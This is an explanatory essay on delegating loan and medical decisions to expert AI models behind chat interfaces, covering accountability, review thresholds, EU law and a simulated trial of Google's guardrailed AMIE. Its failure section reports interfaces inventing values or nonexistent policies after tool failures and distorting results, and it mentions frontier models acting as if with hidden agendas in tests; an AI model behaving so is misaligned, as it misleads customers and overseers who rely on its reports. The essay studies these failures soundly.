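# Delegating decisions to expert AI systems behind a human-facing interface: accountability and trust

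## What happens when an interface speaks for an expert AI system?

Many organisations now answer the public through a conversational program, often one with a name and a friendly manner. In some of these services, the program is an interface to a second AI system, the expert model, which does one narrow task better than most people, such as estimating whether a borrower will repay or checking a prescription. Because the expert model's judgements can lead to someone being refused a loan or a treatment, the organisation usually reserves some decisions for an employee. The customer therefore has a single conversation about a decision that several parties share.

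Engineers can build the interface and the expert model separately. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversational layer added to an existing prediction model without changing it. A language model reads the user's message and determines whether it needs outside information. If so, it picks one of eleven functions. One fetches the prediction, and the other ten handle questions such as why the model gave this result or what would change it. The language model fills in the details the function requires, then puts the result into ordinary sentences. An organisation could replace such an interface without altering the expert model's judgements, or replace the expert model without customers noticing a change in how the system talks.

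### One loan application, step by step

Suppose a consumer lender runs a chat assistant on its website. The assistant speaks for a model that predicts whether applicants will repay their loans. The model's approvals take effect automatically, but a credit officer must approve every refusal. The model is right on 90 of 100 applications, while the officer, working alone from the same files, is right on 80.

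A customer asks the assistant for $8,000 to buy a used car. The assistant checks her identity, asks about her income and how long she has held her job, and pulls her credit file. The model that predicts default cannot read a conversation, so the assistant has to fill in a fixed list of numbers and categories for it. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype close to this example, built using records of 1.3 million past loans. Its model takes eighteen inputs, including annual income, the ratio of debt to income and recent late payments. The order of the steps also matters. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the sequence for a loan assistant as identity check, credit evaluation, financial assessment, risk assessment and then a decision. An assistant that approves the loan without the risk assessment breaks the lender's rules, even though the customer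 gets what she wanted.

The expert model then returns its judgement as a probability. Tiwari's prototype estimates an applicant's chance of default and adjusts the estimate to better match how often borrowers actually default. Someone still has to choose the probability at which an applicant counts as a likely defaulter. Tiwari's cut-off is 0.23, or 23%. Raising it to 0.30 would turn some refusals into approvals, even though the model's predictions would be unchanged. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, similarly argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when an institution turns risk into a probability and opportunity into an eligibility threshold.

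If the customer's score falls below the lender's cut-off, the rule approves her loan and no employee looks at it. If it reaches the cut-off, the software passes the case to the credit officer. Passing a case to a person because a rule requires it or the model is uncertain is called escalation. The officer sees the score, the factors that raised it and perhaps the relevant passage of lending policy, and she confirms or overturns the refusal. The assistant then receives a short record of the outcome and writes the customer a polite paragraph. Other services divide the work differently. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), for instance, a medical system takes the patient's history but leaves individual advice to a physician's later review.

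The model could plausibly outperform the officer. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates than the human process. But "right on 90 of 100" is a simplification, as Tiwari's results show. The prototype classified 65% of loans from 2018 correctly. Borrowers repaid about 84% of those loans, so approving every loan would have scored higher. The prototype scores lower because its cut-off flags many people who would have repaid in order to catch more of those who would not. Accuracy counts these two errors equally, which neither a lender nor an applicant would. The records also cover only loans that lenders granted, so they can't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

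### Who knows, who decides and whom the customer sees

Four parties are involved besides the software. The customer applies to the lender. The operator is the organisation that offers the service, here the lender. The developer is the company that built the expert model or the interface, and the two may well have different developers. The reviewer is the person with authority to approve, change or reject what the expert model proposes, here the credit officer. In the lender example, these parties and the two pieces of software are related as follows.

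| | Information available | Power over the outcome | Visible to the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Her own circumstances, but not the score or the cut-off | Whether to apply, accept or complain | – |
| Interface | Her messages and the result it receives | None formally; in practice, the questions and the wording | Yes |
| Expert model | The inputs that the interface sends | Approvals, through the lender's rule | No |
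| Reviewer | The file, the score and the main factors, but not usually the chat | Whether a refusal stands | Rarely |
| Operator | Lending policy, complaints, repayment records | The cut-off, and which cases need a person | As a brand |
| Developer | Design and test results of its own part | Training, updates, built-in limits | No |

Nobody listed in the table has full information. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about language-model systems in general in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability. They also describe how the customer deals with the system first and the responsible human only later, so the service seems responsive while the person who answers for it is hard to find. A human manner makes this worse because it encourages users to treat AI systems as accountable persons (*Follow the Norm*, 2026). Our applicant will probably argue with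 the assistant, even though it cannot change anything.

Legislators have begun to give customers a way to bypass the interface and reach a person. From 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect a customer to a person within 15 minutes or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). This should help when a conversation is stuck, but it may help less with a refused loan, because the person the customer reaches need not be the officer who confirmed the refusal.

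### Handing over a task and answering for it

Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority to act and some responsibility for the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that this makes it more than dividing a job into parts. Delegation can also form a chain, as when the lender hands the conversation to the assistant and the assistant hands the prediction to the default model. The lender separately hands the decision on refusals to the officer.

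Responsibility, meaning a duty to see that a task is done properly, is harder to pass down that chain than authority. The default model has authority, since its approvals move money, but it has no duties. Tomašev and colleagues observe that delegation between people traditionally ties authority to responsibility, and warn that without an equivalent for AI it becomes hard to tell who is at fault.

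Accountability concerns what happens after a decision. Much of the AI literature borrows its definition from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, which defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a manager, a court, a parliament or an ombudsman. Consequences need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information. Bovens does not count transparency as accountability either, because an organisation can publish a great deal that no particular forum examines.

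The credit officer fits this definition. Her head of department can ask why she let a refusal stand, judge the answer and take away her signing authority. The lender fits it too, with a regulator or a court as the forum, but the assistant does not. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. A chat assistant can be questioned, but it has no obligation to anyone, and no penalty can matter to it. If its answers are to count as an account of the decision, some person or organisation has to take responsibility for them.

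Liability is a legal duty to compensate, to stop doing something or to pay a penalty. Chaturvedi and colleagues warn against confusing it with accountability. For example, the lender might settle a claim without ever explaining the refusal, and the officer might have to justify a refusal to her manager even if it broke no law. An operator can also be liable for its interface's words alone. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (2024) recounts how a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong advice on bereavement fares.

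Trust is an attitude towards a person or system, and reliance is acting on what that person or system says. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, argue that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex to understand fully in practice. That is the customer's situation, and to a large extent the officer's. But a person may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes. An applicant whom every other lender has refused is in that position. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experimental evidence that a task's complexity and uncertainty change how much people rely on AI without changing how much they trust it. A survey showing that customers trust an assistant is therefore weak evidence about what they do with its advice.

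Overreliance is following advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes it as usually unintentional, in that people do not set out to offload their responsibility. To reduce it, most researchers aim for calibrated trust, which matches how dependable the system is on the task at hand. Simply lowering trust may lead people to avoid a useful system altogether. For the credit officer, calibrated trust would mean expecting the model to be right nine times in ten, though she still would not know which files it had got wrong.

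### Four places where it can fail

The interface can invent an answer or distort the model's answer, the model can be wrong, or the reviewer can let an error through.

When an expert model returns nothing usable, the interface may invent an answer. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a language model request an exact value, such as a bank balance, from an internal system that was set up to return nothing useful. The main analysis covered 688 such requests. Under a typical operator's instructions, 14.1% of the replies were dishonest: the model stated a value it did not have, or it blamed a policy or limitation that did not exist. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the failure was labelled. None of the replies were dishonest when the system returned an error message, but 45.3% were when it reported success with the value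 blanked out. Requiring the model to state whether the retrieval had worked before it answered cut the overall rate to 0.87%. The main model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is well behind current models, so the exact rates may not carry over. Labelling failures probably still matters, because when an expert model fails silently, the interface has to guess that anything went wrong.

An interface can distort an expert system's results even when it is working normally. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, between 91.5% and 93.6% of the interface's replies faithfully preserved what the underlying system had returned, so roughly one reply in twelve to sixteen did not. The language model was small and the test had only 71 questions. Older interfaces, which insert results into fixed sentences, rarely make this mistake, but they handle follow-up questions badly. In a trial with 30 people, users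 finished tasks more accurately and in fewer turns with the language model. An operator who chooses it for better conversation therefore accepts some risk of distortion. The interface can also distort what the customer tells the expert system. Balaji and colleagues found assistants that replaced a customer's credit score of 720 with 700, a figure that appeared as an example in the software's own instructions. The default model may then give a sound judgement based on the wrong score.

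The invented lender knows in advance that the expert model is wrong ten times in every hundred, but even a capable interface may not notice these mistakes. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by replacing their tools' results with plausible but false ones. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time with every kind of tool, and 68% of the time with web search. False results frequently displaced correct answers that the models had given without any tool. Some models questioned the result in their written reasoning and even stated the right answer there. A lending assistant is even less able to catch mistakes, because it has no independent way to estimate whether a stranger will repay.

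Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. Ji, drawing on earlier studies, notes that it can arise even when a person keeps formal authority. In the lender's case, the officer need not be lazy to develop it. An officer who is right on 80 files and knows that the model is right on 90 has a good reason to defer to it, but habitually deferring also lets the model's errors through.

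The officer's signature also covers less of the process than it seems to. She sees only refusals, so she can't catch a loan that the model wrongly approves. She signs before the assistant writes to the customer, so an invented or distorted explanation can go out after the last human check. The customer receives the same courteous paragraph whichever of these has happened. Finding out which requires comparing what the customer typed, what the assistant sent to the model, what the model returned and what the officer saw. The customer has only the first of those records.

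## If the system is better at the task, why may it not decide alone?

The lender's model is right on 90 applications in 100 and the credit officer on 80, yet the model may not refuse anyone without her approval. People usually give five reasons for a rule like this. The model may lack facts that a person could find out. Some errors are grave or hard to undo. Some choices depend on what the affected person wants. The law sometimes requires a human decision. Somebody has to be able to answer for the result. These reasons do not all support the same arrangement, and several do not support the lender's rule.

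### What a better average leaves out

A model's accuracy is an average over cases that look alike in its inputs. Suppose our applicant made two late payments because her bank froze her account by mistake, and she can prove it. The default model has an input for late payments but none for the reason behind them, so it scores her like anyone else who paid late twice. An officer who knows about the bank's mistake can judge this application better than the model, even though she is less accurate on average. But the officer usually doesn't see the chat in which the applicant would have mentioned it. If she reads only what the model read, she is a less accurate judge of the same evidence. This is a good reason to give her more information before asking for her signature.

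Tomašev and colleagues list eleven characteristics of a task that bear on how to delegate it, and two of them concern failure. Criticality is how important the task is and how severe the consequences of failure would be. Reversibility is the degree to which someone can undo the task's effects. Drafting an email is reversible, for example, but sending one is not. If a reversible task fails, they would let the system hand it to another agent automatically, but if the task is irreversible and highly critical, they would have the system stop at once or escalate to a person.

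By this test, the lender's rule of letting only approvals take effect without an officer looks odd, because a refused applicant can appeal or try elsewhere, while the lender may never recover the money it pays out on a bad loan. The rule makes more sense if we judge criticality by the customer's loss instead of the lender's. The lender can spread its losses over thousands of loans, but a wrong refusal falls on one person, who may lose the car and perhaps the job she needed it for.

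Verifiability is how easy and inexpensive it is to check the outcome. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so it matters little who or what wrote it. Nobody can check a loan refusal like this, because rejected applicants leave no repayment record. Tomašev and colleagues would split such a task into smaller ones until somebody can check each part. The lender can confirm the applicant's income separately, for example, which might catch a wrong input, but nobody can check the prediction itself when the decision is made. That is normally an argument for human oversight, but it also weakens the case for relying on the officer, since she will rarely learn whether the refusals she confirmed were right.

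A decision is subjective to the extent that success depends on preference. A three-year loan may cost less in total, while a six-year loan has lower monthly payments. The model can calculate the cost of both, but however accurate it is, it can't settle which one a particular borrower should want. Many medical choices are also subjective, such as whether to accept severe side effects from a treatment that might prolong life. I think none of the five grounds for not letting the system decide alone is stronger, but this one reserves the choice for the customer or the patient.

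 A credit officer has no better claim than the model to make it for them.

A person or an organisation must be accountable for the system's decisions, but that does not require a person to approve every case. The lender's head of credit can answer for the cut-off and for the refusals as a whole, and she has more control over both than an officer has over a file read in a few minutes. For long chains of delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", set points at which a party must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for fresh authority. An officer who signs without real control may do little except take the blame, a position researchers call a "moral crumple zone".

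### How closely must the system's aims match?

Even an accurate system might pursue the wrong goal. The principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to an agent with different motivations. The agent may then put its own interests first or withhold information. Tomašev and colleagues say that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they note that frontier models have behaved as if they had one in controlled tests. With a much simpler loan-default model, the problem is an incomplete objective. The developer trained it to predict missed payments, but the lender also wants its lending to be profitable, lawful and fair.

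Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, argue that people should not limit delegation to systems that share their values. People already let advisers manage their investments, for example, even though they would rather not pay the advisers' fees. In the paper's model, a principal must choose whether to let an agent decide for her while she is unsure of both its beliefs and its values. Her choice depends on the agent's accuracy, its alignment with her values, and its reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to.

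The main result separates two kinds of delegation. Universal delegation means that, for every decision problem she might face, the principal expects the agent's choice to be at least as good for her as any option she could pick herself. If the two share the same values, this requires what the paper calls total trust. Whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*, she must expect it to be at least *t* as well:

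E[X | the agent's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t.

If the agent's values may differ from those of the person delegating, she must also agree with its ranking of the options once she learns what it believes and wants. Few agents would meet that standard. Delegating one kind of problem requires far less, because she only has to expect better results from the agent on the problems that are likely to come up.

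One of the paper's examples shows how misalignment can outweigh the benefit of better information. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she makes 2 on average. Bob gets to rule out one of the wrong values before he decides. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, his choices would make her 2.33 on average. But opening the box is worth either 4 more or 3 less to Bob than to Alice, with equal probability, so he sometimes leaves it shut when she would want it open. With Bob deciding, she makes about 1.92 on average, less than the 2 she would make alone.

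An agent's reach can make delegation worthwhile even when its values differ slightly from those of the person delegating. In another example, Bob and Alice have identical beliefs and values, but Bob has access to two extra boxes that always pay, which raises the average return per box from 0.67 to 1.90. Alice would therefore gain from hiring him even if he charged a modest fee, which is a small misalignment. Reach can also make delegation worse, even when values are fully shared, if it exposes the agent to problems with worse options.

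Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility. They admit that this rarely holds in practice and offer their results as a benchmark. Still, their analysis helps to explain why the lender can accept a default model whose objective is incomplete. The default model can only approve a loan or pass the file on. If the lender let it set interest rates or pursue late payers, the same objective could do much more damage, and good results on approvals would be little help in deciding whether to allow it.

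### When a review is worth its cost

The lender can estimate roughly when the officer's review is worth its cost. Suppose a review costs $15, an error costs $1,000, and the officer catches 30% of the errors in the files she reviews. If the chance that the model is wrong on a given file is *p*, a review saves *p* × 0.30 × $1,000 on average, or $300 × *p*. That exceeds $15 when *p* is above 5%. The lender should escalate files above this threshold and let the model decide the rest.

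The model is wrong on 10% of files overall, so having the officer review every file would pay, but reviewing only the borderline files would pay more. If 60 of every 100 files are clear, with a 2% chance of error, and 40 are borderline, with a 22% chance, the expected total is still ten errors. Reviewing all 100 costs $1,500 and catches three errors, for a net gain of $1,500. Reviewing only the 40 borderline files costs $600 and catches about 2.6 errors, for a net gain of $2,040.

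This calculation leaves out cases where the reviewing officer overturns a correct judgement by the model. If the officer does this to 2% of the model's correct judgements, and each of those mistakes also costs $1,000, the threshold more than doubles. Changing other assumptions shifts the threshold just as much.

| Assumption | Review pays when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| The original example | 5% |
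| An error costs $10,000 | 0.5% |
| The officer catches only 10% of errors | 15% |
| The officer also spoils 2% of correct judgements | about 11% |

Criticality and irreversibility lower the threshold by making errors more harmful, while poor verifiability raises it by reducing the share of errors a reviewer can catch. A task can therefore be serious enough to seem to need a reviewer even though a reviewer would achieve little. Subjectivity can't be included in this calculation, because without an agreed right answer there is no error to weigh.

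The catch rate also depends on the relative standing of the parties. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large gap in experience or rank can stop a junior crew member from voicing a concern. They worry that an AI agent might likewise be too compliant to challenge a bad request. In the lender's case, the model's better record could make the officer hesitate to challenge its decisions.

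The hardest number to estimate is *p*, how often the model's decisions on similar files turn out to be wrong. It differs from the default score, which estimates whether the borrower will fail to repay. For refusals, the lender has very little evidence from which to estimate *p*. If it based the threshold on a confident but mistaken estimate, the model's worst errors would bypass the officer.

### What the law reserves for people

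If cost were the only concern, the lender should let the model refuse the clearest cases without the officer. European Union (EU) law may prevent this. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

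Article 22 allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore doesn't always require an officer to approve a refusal beforehand. Where an exception applies, it may be enough that someone can reconsider the refusal afterwards.

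The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, that lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

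The Court rejected that division of labour. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision, because the lender drew "strongly" on the result. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. The Court also noted that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, even though it could, and the bank generally would not have the information to meet any duty it had. The Court added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

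This matters for any operator that buys an expert model's output from another company. If its officers follow the score nearly every time, the score may count as the decision even if an officer signs off on it. The ruling's reach is less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The facts would be different for a lender whose officers often depart from the score and can explain why. The Court did not specify how often officers must follow a score for their reliance to count as strong.

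When the lender runs its own model, the dispute is more likely to be about whether the officer has a real part in the decision. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, describes an automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. According to the campaign group EDRi (2026), it would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states seem to have resisted this change, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that their early compromise text appeared to drop it. Member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks on a final text must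 wait until the European Parliament agrees its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks conclude.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the British version of Article 22 with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions, provided that people can learn of them, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British lender therefore has more room than an EU one to refuse loans automatically, as long as a person is available afterwards.

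### Who should choose which cases go to a person?

With a threshold, software chooses which cases go to a human. Alternatively, an officer can decide which files to open, or a customer can decide when to ask for a human. There is little experimental evidence on how well people make these choices, and it isn't encouraging.

In a 2022 study by Fügener and colleagues, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, people and an AI system classified images. The system was better than the participants, and it did better still when it passed some images to them. When the participants chose which images to hand over, they gained little because they misjudged which ones they could classify themselves. Dislike of the AI did not seem to be the reason. This supports letting the system choose which cases to pass to people, at least for tasks where its uncertainty is a fair guide to its errors.

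*Delegating or Doing?* (Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people are less willing to delegate riskier tasks. In the experiment, 73 undergraduates completed sixteen tasks in a program for managing a website. Fifty of them could use an AI assistant, and half of those had instructions to rely on it as much as possible. The tasks involved reading, creating, updating or deleting records. Deletions were the riskiest, so people who delegated according to risk would be expected to use the assistant least for them. Participants sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion task and 0.25 per update task, and the differences between types of task were not statistically significant.

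Differences between participants mattered much more, accounting for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. Even some people told to rely on it barely did. Dizon and colleagues treat the result on risk as inconclusive, because a count of messages cannot show whether people took more care over deletions. The stakes were also low, because the records belonged to a program built for the study. The experiment tested whether people delegated, but not whether they delegated the right things.

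Even so, an operator would be unwise to rely on customers to hold back risky requests. Dizon and colleagues recommend building confirmation steps, previews and ways to undo an action into the assistant. For the lender, that means deciding in advance which requests need an officer. Customers should still be able to ask for one, because a customer may know about the frozen bank account when nothing in the model's inputs would trigger a review.

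### The case for letting it decide alone

Review takes the officer's time and delays the decision. While a file waits, another buyer may take the car the applicant wants. Delaying an urgent prescription could do more harm than the error the review is meant to prevent. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model may also replace good decisions with bad ones, so experiments have to test whether sign-off improves decisions at all.

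Requiring too many reviews can also make the important ones less careful. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people who are constantly asked for approval stop examining the requests closely. An officer who has just confirmed sixty obvious refusals, for example, is probably less likely to examine the next one. They would let tasks with low criticality or low uncertainty run without interruption, and require a justification or manual intervention when uncertainty rises. For routine tasks that are easy to reverse, they would give agents standing permission to act.

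If the model handles every easy file, the officer sees only difficult ones and may lose her sense of what an ordinary application looks like. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people work that the system could have done, to keep up their skills. This can also help the lender check the model. If officers assess a random sample of the clear files without first seeing the model's answer, their disagreements with it can reveal errors that its own estimate of uncertainty misses. The threshold alone would not justify reviewing any of these files, but without such reviews the lender has little basis for trusting the threshold.

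The case for full automation is strongest when errors do little harm and can be reversed, a customer can quickly reach someone with the power to change the result, and the operator accepts responsibility for all the system's decisions. Approving a small loan comes close to meeting these conditions, but refusing an applicant whom every other lender has turned down does not, even if the model is just as accurate in that case. Operators can also start with a person reviewing every case and withdraw the review as evidence accumulates, which is the approach behind Utah's medical pilots.

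## Can an interface be kept from giving the decision itself?

Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if the interface reveals the likely outcome first. If the lender's assistant tells an applicant that she has little chance of a loan, she may give up on the car before the credit officer opens her file. The lender can prevent this fairly easily. Because the assistant collects a fixed list of inputs, the software can withhold the default model's score from the assistant until the officer has signed.

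Medical interviews are harder to separate from diagnosis in this way, because the questions depend on which diagnoses are likely. A doctor who suspects an inflamed gallbladder asks exactly where the pain is, and the answer strengthens or weakens the suspicion. An interface that interviews patients well therefore needs a list of possible diagnoses while it talks to them. It also has to keep that list from patients, even if they are frightened and ask for it directly.

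Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues at Google tested whether a language model can interview patients without giving them individual medical advice. Their July 2025 paper, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describes guardrailed AMIE, a restricted version of the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer, Google's research system for medical conversations. Guardrailed AMIE interviews the patient by text chat and gives a proposed diagnosis and plan to a physician, who decides what to tell the patient. The same language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, serves as both the interface and the expert model, under different instructions.

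### How guardrailed AMIE works

Vedadi and colleagues count a specific diagnosis as individual medical advice when it is based on the patient's symptoms, history or test results. They also count a recommendation that fits the patient's particular needs, such as a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits.

The dialogue agent, which talks to the patient, works in three phases. During intake, it asks about the main complaint, other symptoms and the patient's medical background. Before each reply, it updates a summary of what the patient has said and uses it to choose the next question. It moves on once it has enough information for a first list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis) or reaches a turn limit. In the second phase, it tests that list by asking questions whose answers would favour one diagnosis over another, and revises the list at every turn. In the last phase, it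 summarises the conversation, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, invites questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

The developers instructed the dialogue agent not to give advice, but they did not consider this enough. Patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give them. A separate guardrail agent therefore screens every reply before the patient sees it. Its instructions define individual advice and give many examples, and the developers refined them using older AMIE conversations that medical students had labelled. If the guardrail agent finds advice, it rewrites the reply at most three times, to limit the patient's wait. An operator copying this design would have to decide what the patient sees if the third rewrite still contains advice. A fixed sentence referring the question to the physician would probably be safest.

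After the conversation, another agent writes a structured record called a SOAP note, which has four sections: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (the likely diagnoses) and plan. The agent writes them in that order, so it summarises the evidence before interpreting it. It then drafts a message telling the patient the diagnosis and the next steps.

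The physician reviews all this on one screen, which Google designed with the help of ten outpatient doctors. The transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can edit everything except the transcript. She then either sends the message or has the patient come back for a follow-up consultation. Unlike the lender's credit officer, she can check any line of the note against what the patient wrote.

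She can also do the review whenever she has time, which is the design's main practical attraction. The telehealth company Alan Health uses a stricter arrangement for its chatbot, Mo. A general practitioner has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the conversation. Such a service can hold only as many conversations as its doctors can follow.

### What the simulated trial found

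Vedadi and colleagues tested the system on 60 invented cases, with actors playing the patients. Under UK guidance, physician associates are expected to handle half of the conditions independently, and the other half were generally harder. The researchers told the actors not to expect a diagnosis, but the scripts still had them voice worries and ask questions, including about what was wrong with them.

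Each actor played the same case three times: once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, professions that often work under a physician's supervision. The 40 clinicians followed the same restrictions as the AI and wrote the same kind of note and message. Experienced physicians reviewed each case without knowing whether an AI or a person had conducted the interview. The researchers asked them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Another 19 physicians then rated the conversations, notes and decisions.

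| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Conversations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Draft message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Physician's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
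| Overall result rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

The AI withheld advice about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did, since the difference between 90.0% and 91.7% is a single conversation. The early-career physicians did much worse, but this is weak evidence about their ability. Medical schools often teach students to form a diagnosis as they take the history, and physicians in independent practice normally tell patients what they think. Nobody had trained these physicians to hold back. An AI system that follows written instructions has an advantage in such an artificial task.

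Withholding the diagnosis did not seem to make the AI's interviews worse. The AI covered 64.2% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. An automated rater judged the diagnoses in the table, and the independent physicians also preferred the AI's diagnoses. Treatment plans were weaker for the AI and both groups of clinicians. The AI's plans contained only 38.5% of the next steps that the case writers considered correct, slightly more than the clinicians' plans did.

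Text chat probably accounts for some of the AI's lead over the clinicians. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), a later AMIE paper, includes a small pilot that compared text, audio and video. Physicians scored 57.5% on history-taking when they had to type and 77.5% when they could talk, while AMIE scored 78.3% in both cases. The pilot used automated scoring and had wide margins of error, but it suggests that a text-chat trial underrates physicians at history-taking, the task guardrailed AMIE performs.

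The overseeing physicians spent about 40% less time on each of the AI's cases than physicians in an earlier AMIE study had spent on a full text consultation. This figure compares two different studies and leaves out the follow-up consultations that the overseeing physicians requested in four of the 60 cases. Reviewing the AI's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because the AI's notes were much longer. In interviews, the physicians described reviewing and editing as hard work.

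The physicians' edits improved the AI's diagnosis in four cases (6.7%), made it worse in thirteen (21.7%) and made it neither better nor worse in the rest. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of this could be regression towards the mean, because the AI's diagnoses started out better and changes had more room to harm them. Many edits also had other purposes, such as shortening the note or adding advice on when to seek urgent care. Edits to the AI's plans tended to improve the follow-up arrangements but made the choice of tests worse. One simulated trial can't show whether sign-off helps in general, but here the physician's approval did more to establish who was responsible than to correct the diagnosis.

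The overseeing physicians did consistently correct invented or misremembered details, according to the researchers. All the notes contained such details, at a rate of 12.5% for the AI, 14.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and 21% for the early-career physicians. In one case the AI left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then argued that an inflamed gallbladder was less likely because the pain was absent.

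These results also show that restricting the interface does little to limit the AI's influence. The patient gets no answer until a physician agrees, but the AI chooses the questions and gives the physician a finished diagnosis, a plan and a message ready to send. In 56 of 60 cases, the physician sent a version of that message.

### Where information becomes advice

The 90% figure depends on what the rater counted as advice. A single rater judged each conversation in the trial, and raters often disagree about this. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed on 80% of them. The AI's true rate could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 90%. Its advantage over the early-career physicians is more certain, because the physicians also committed nine clear breaches and the AI committed none.

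Even a perfect record in 60 conversations is statistically compatible with a true rate of clear breaches of up to about 5%. A service that held 10,000 conversations a month could not rule out several hundred monthly breaches on this evidence, so it would need to keep checking samples of its own transcripts.

The borderline cases in the trial show why raters disagree:

- Guardrailed AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed record of her blood pressure and added "but for now, that's fine". It may have meant that the missing record was fine, but a patient could easily hear that her blood pressure was.
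- A patient had already received a laboratory report after a miscarriage and did not understand the term "complete mole". A nurse practitioner explained that it is a kind of abnormal pregnancy that is never viable and can be linked to cancer. So far this was general information, but he or she went on to say that the patient's hormone level should be monitored, which is closer to a recommendation.
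- An early-career physician ended a consultation about epilepsy medication in pregnancy by ordering blood tests, before the overseeing physician had agreed. This was a clear breach.

A simple test for what the interface may say is whether it would tell every user the same thing. It could explain a medical term or a lender's published policy on late payments, but not comment on a particular patient's reading or an applicant's chances. This test doesn't cover what people infer from the interface's questions. A patient who mentions tiredness and then gets three questions about weight loss and bleeding can guess what the system is considering. No guardrail agent could remove such hints without also removing the questions that make the interview useful.

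Refusing to answer can also reveal the decision. When an actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, guardrailed AMIE acknowledged the worry and replied that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss possibilities. That reply reveals nothing as long as every patient gets it and a physician reviews every case. But the lender sends the credit officer only the applications its model would reject, so an applicant who is told "an officer will look at your application" can work out that the model would reject hers. The lender could avoid this by promising everyone an answer the next day, but customers with easy approvals would then lose their immediate decision.

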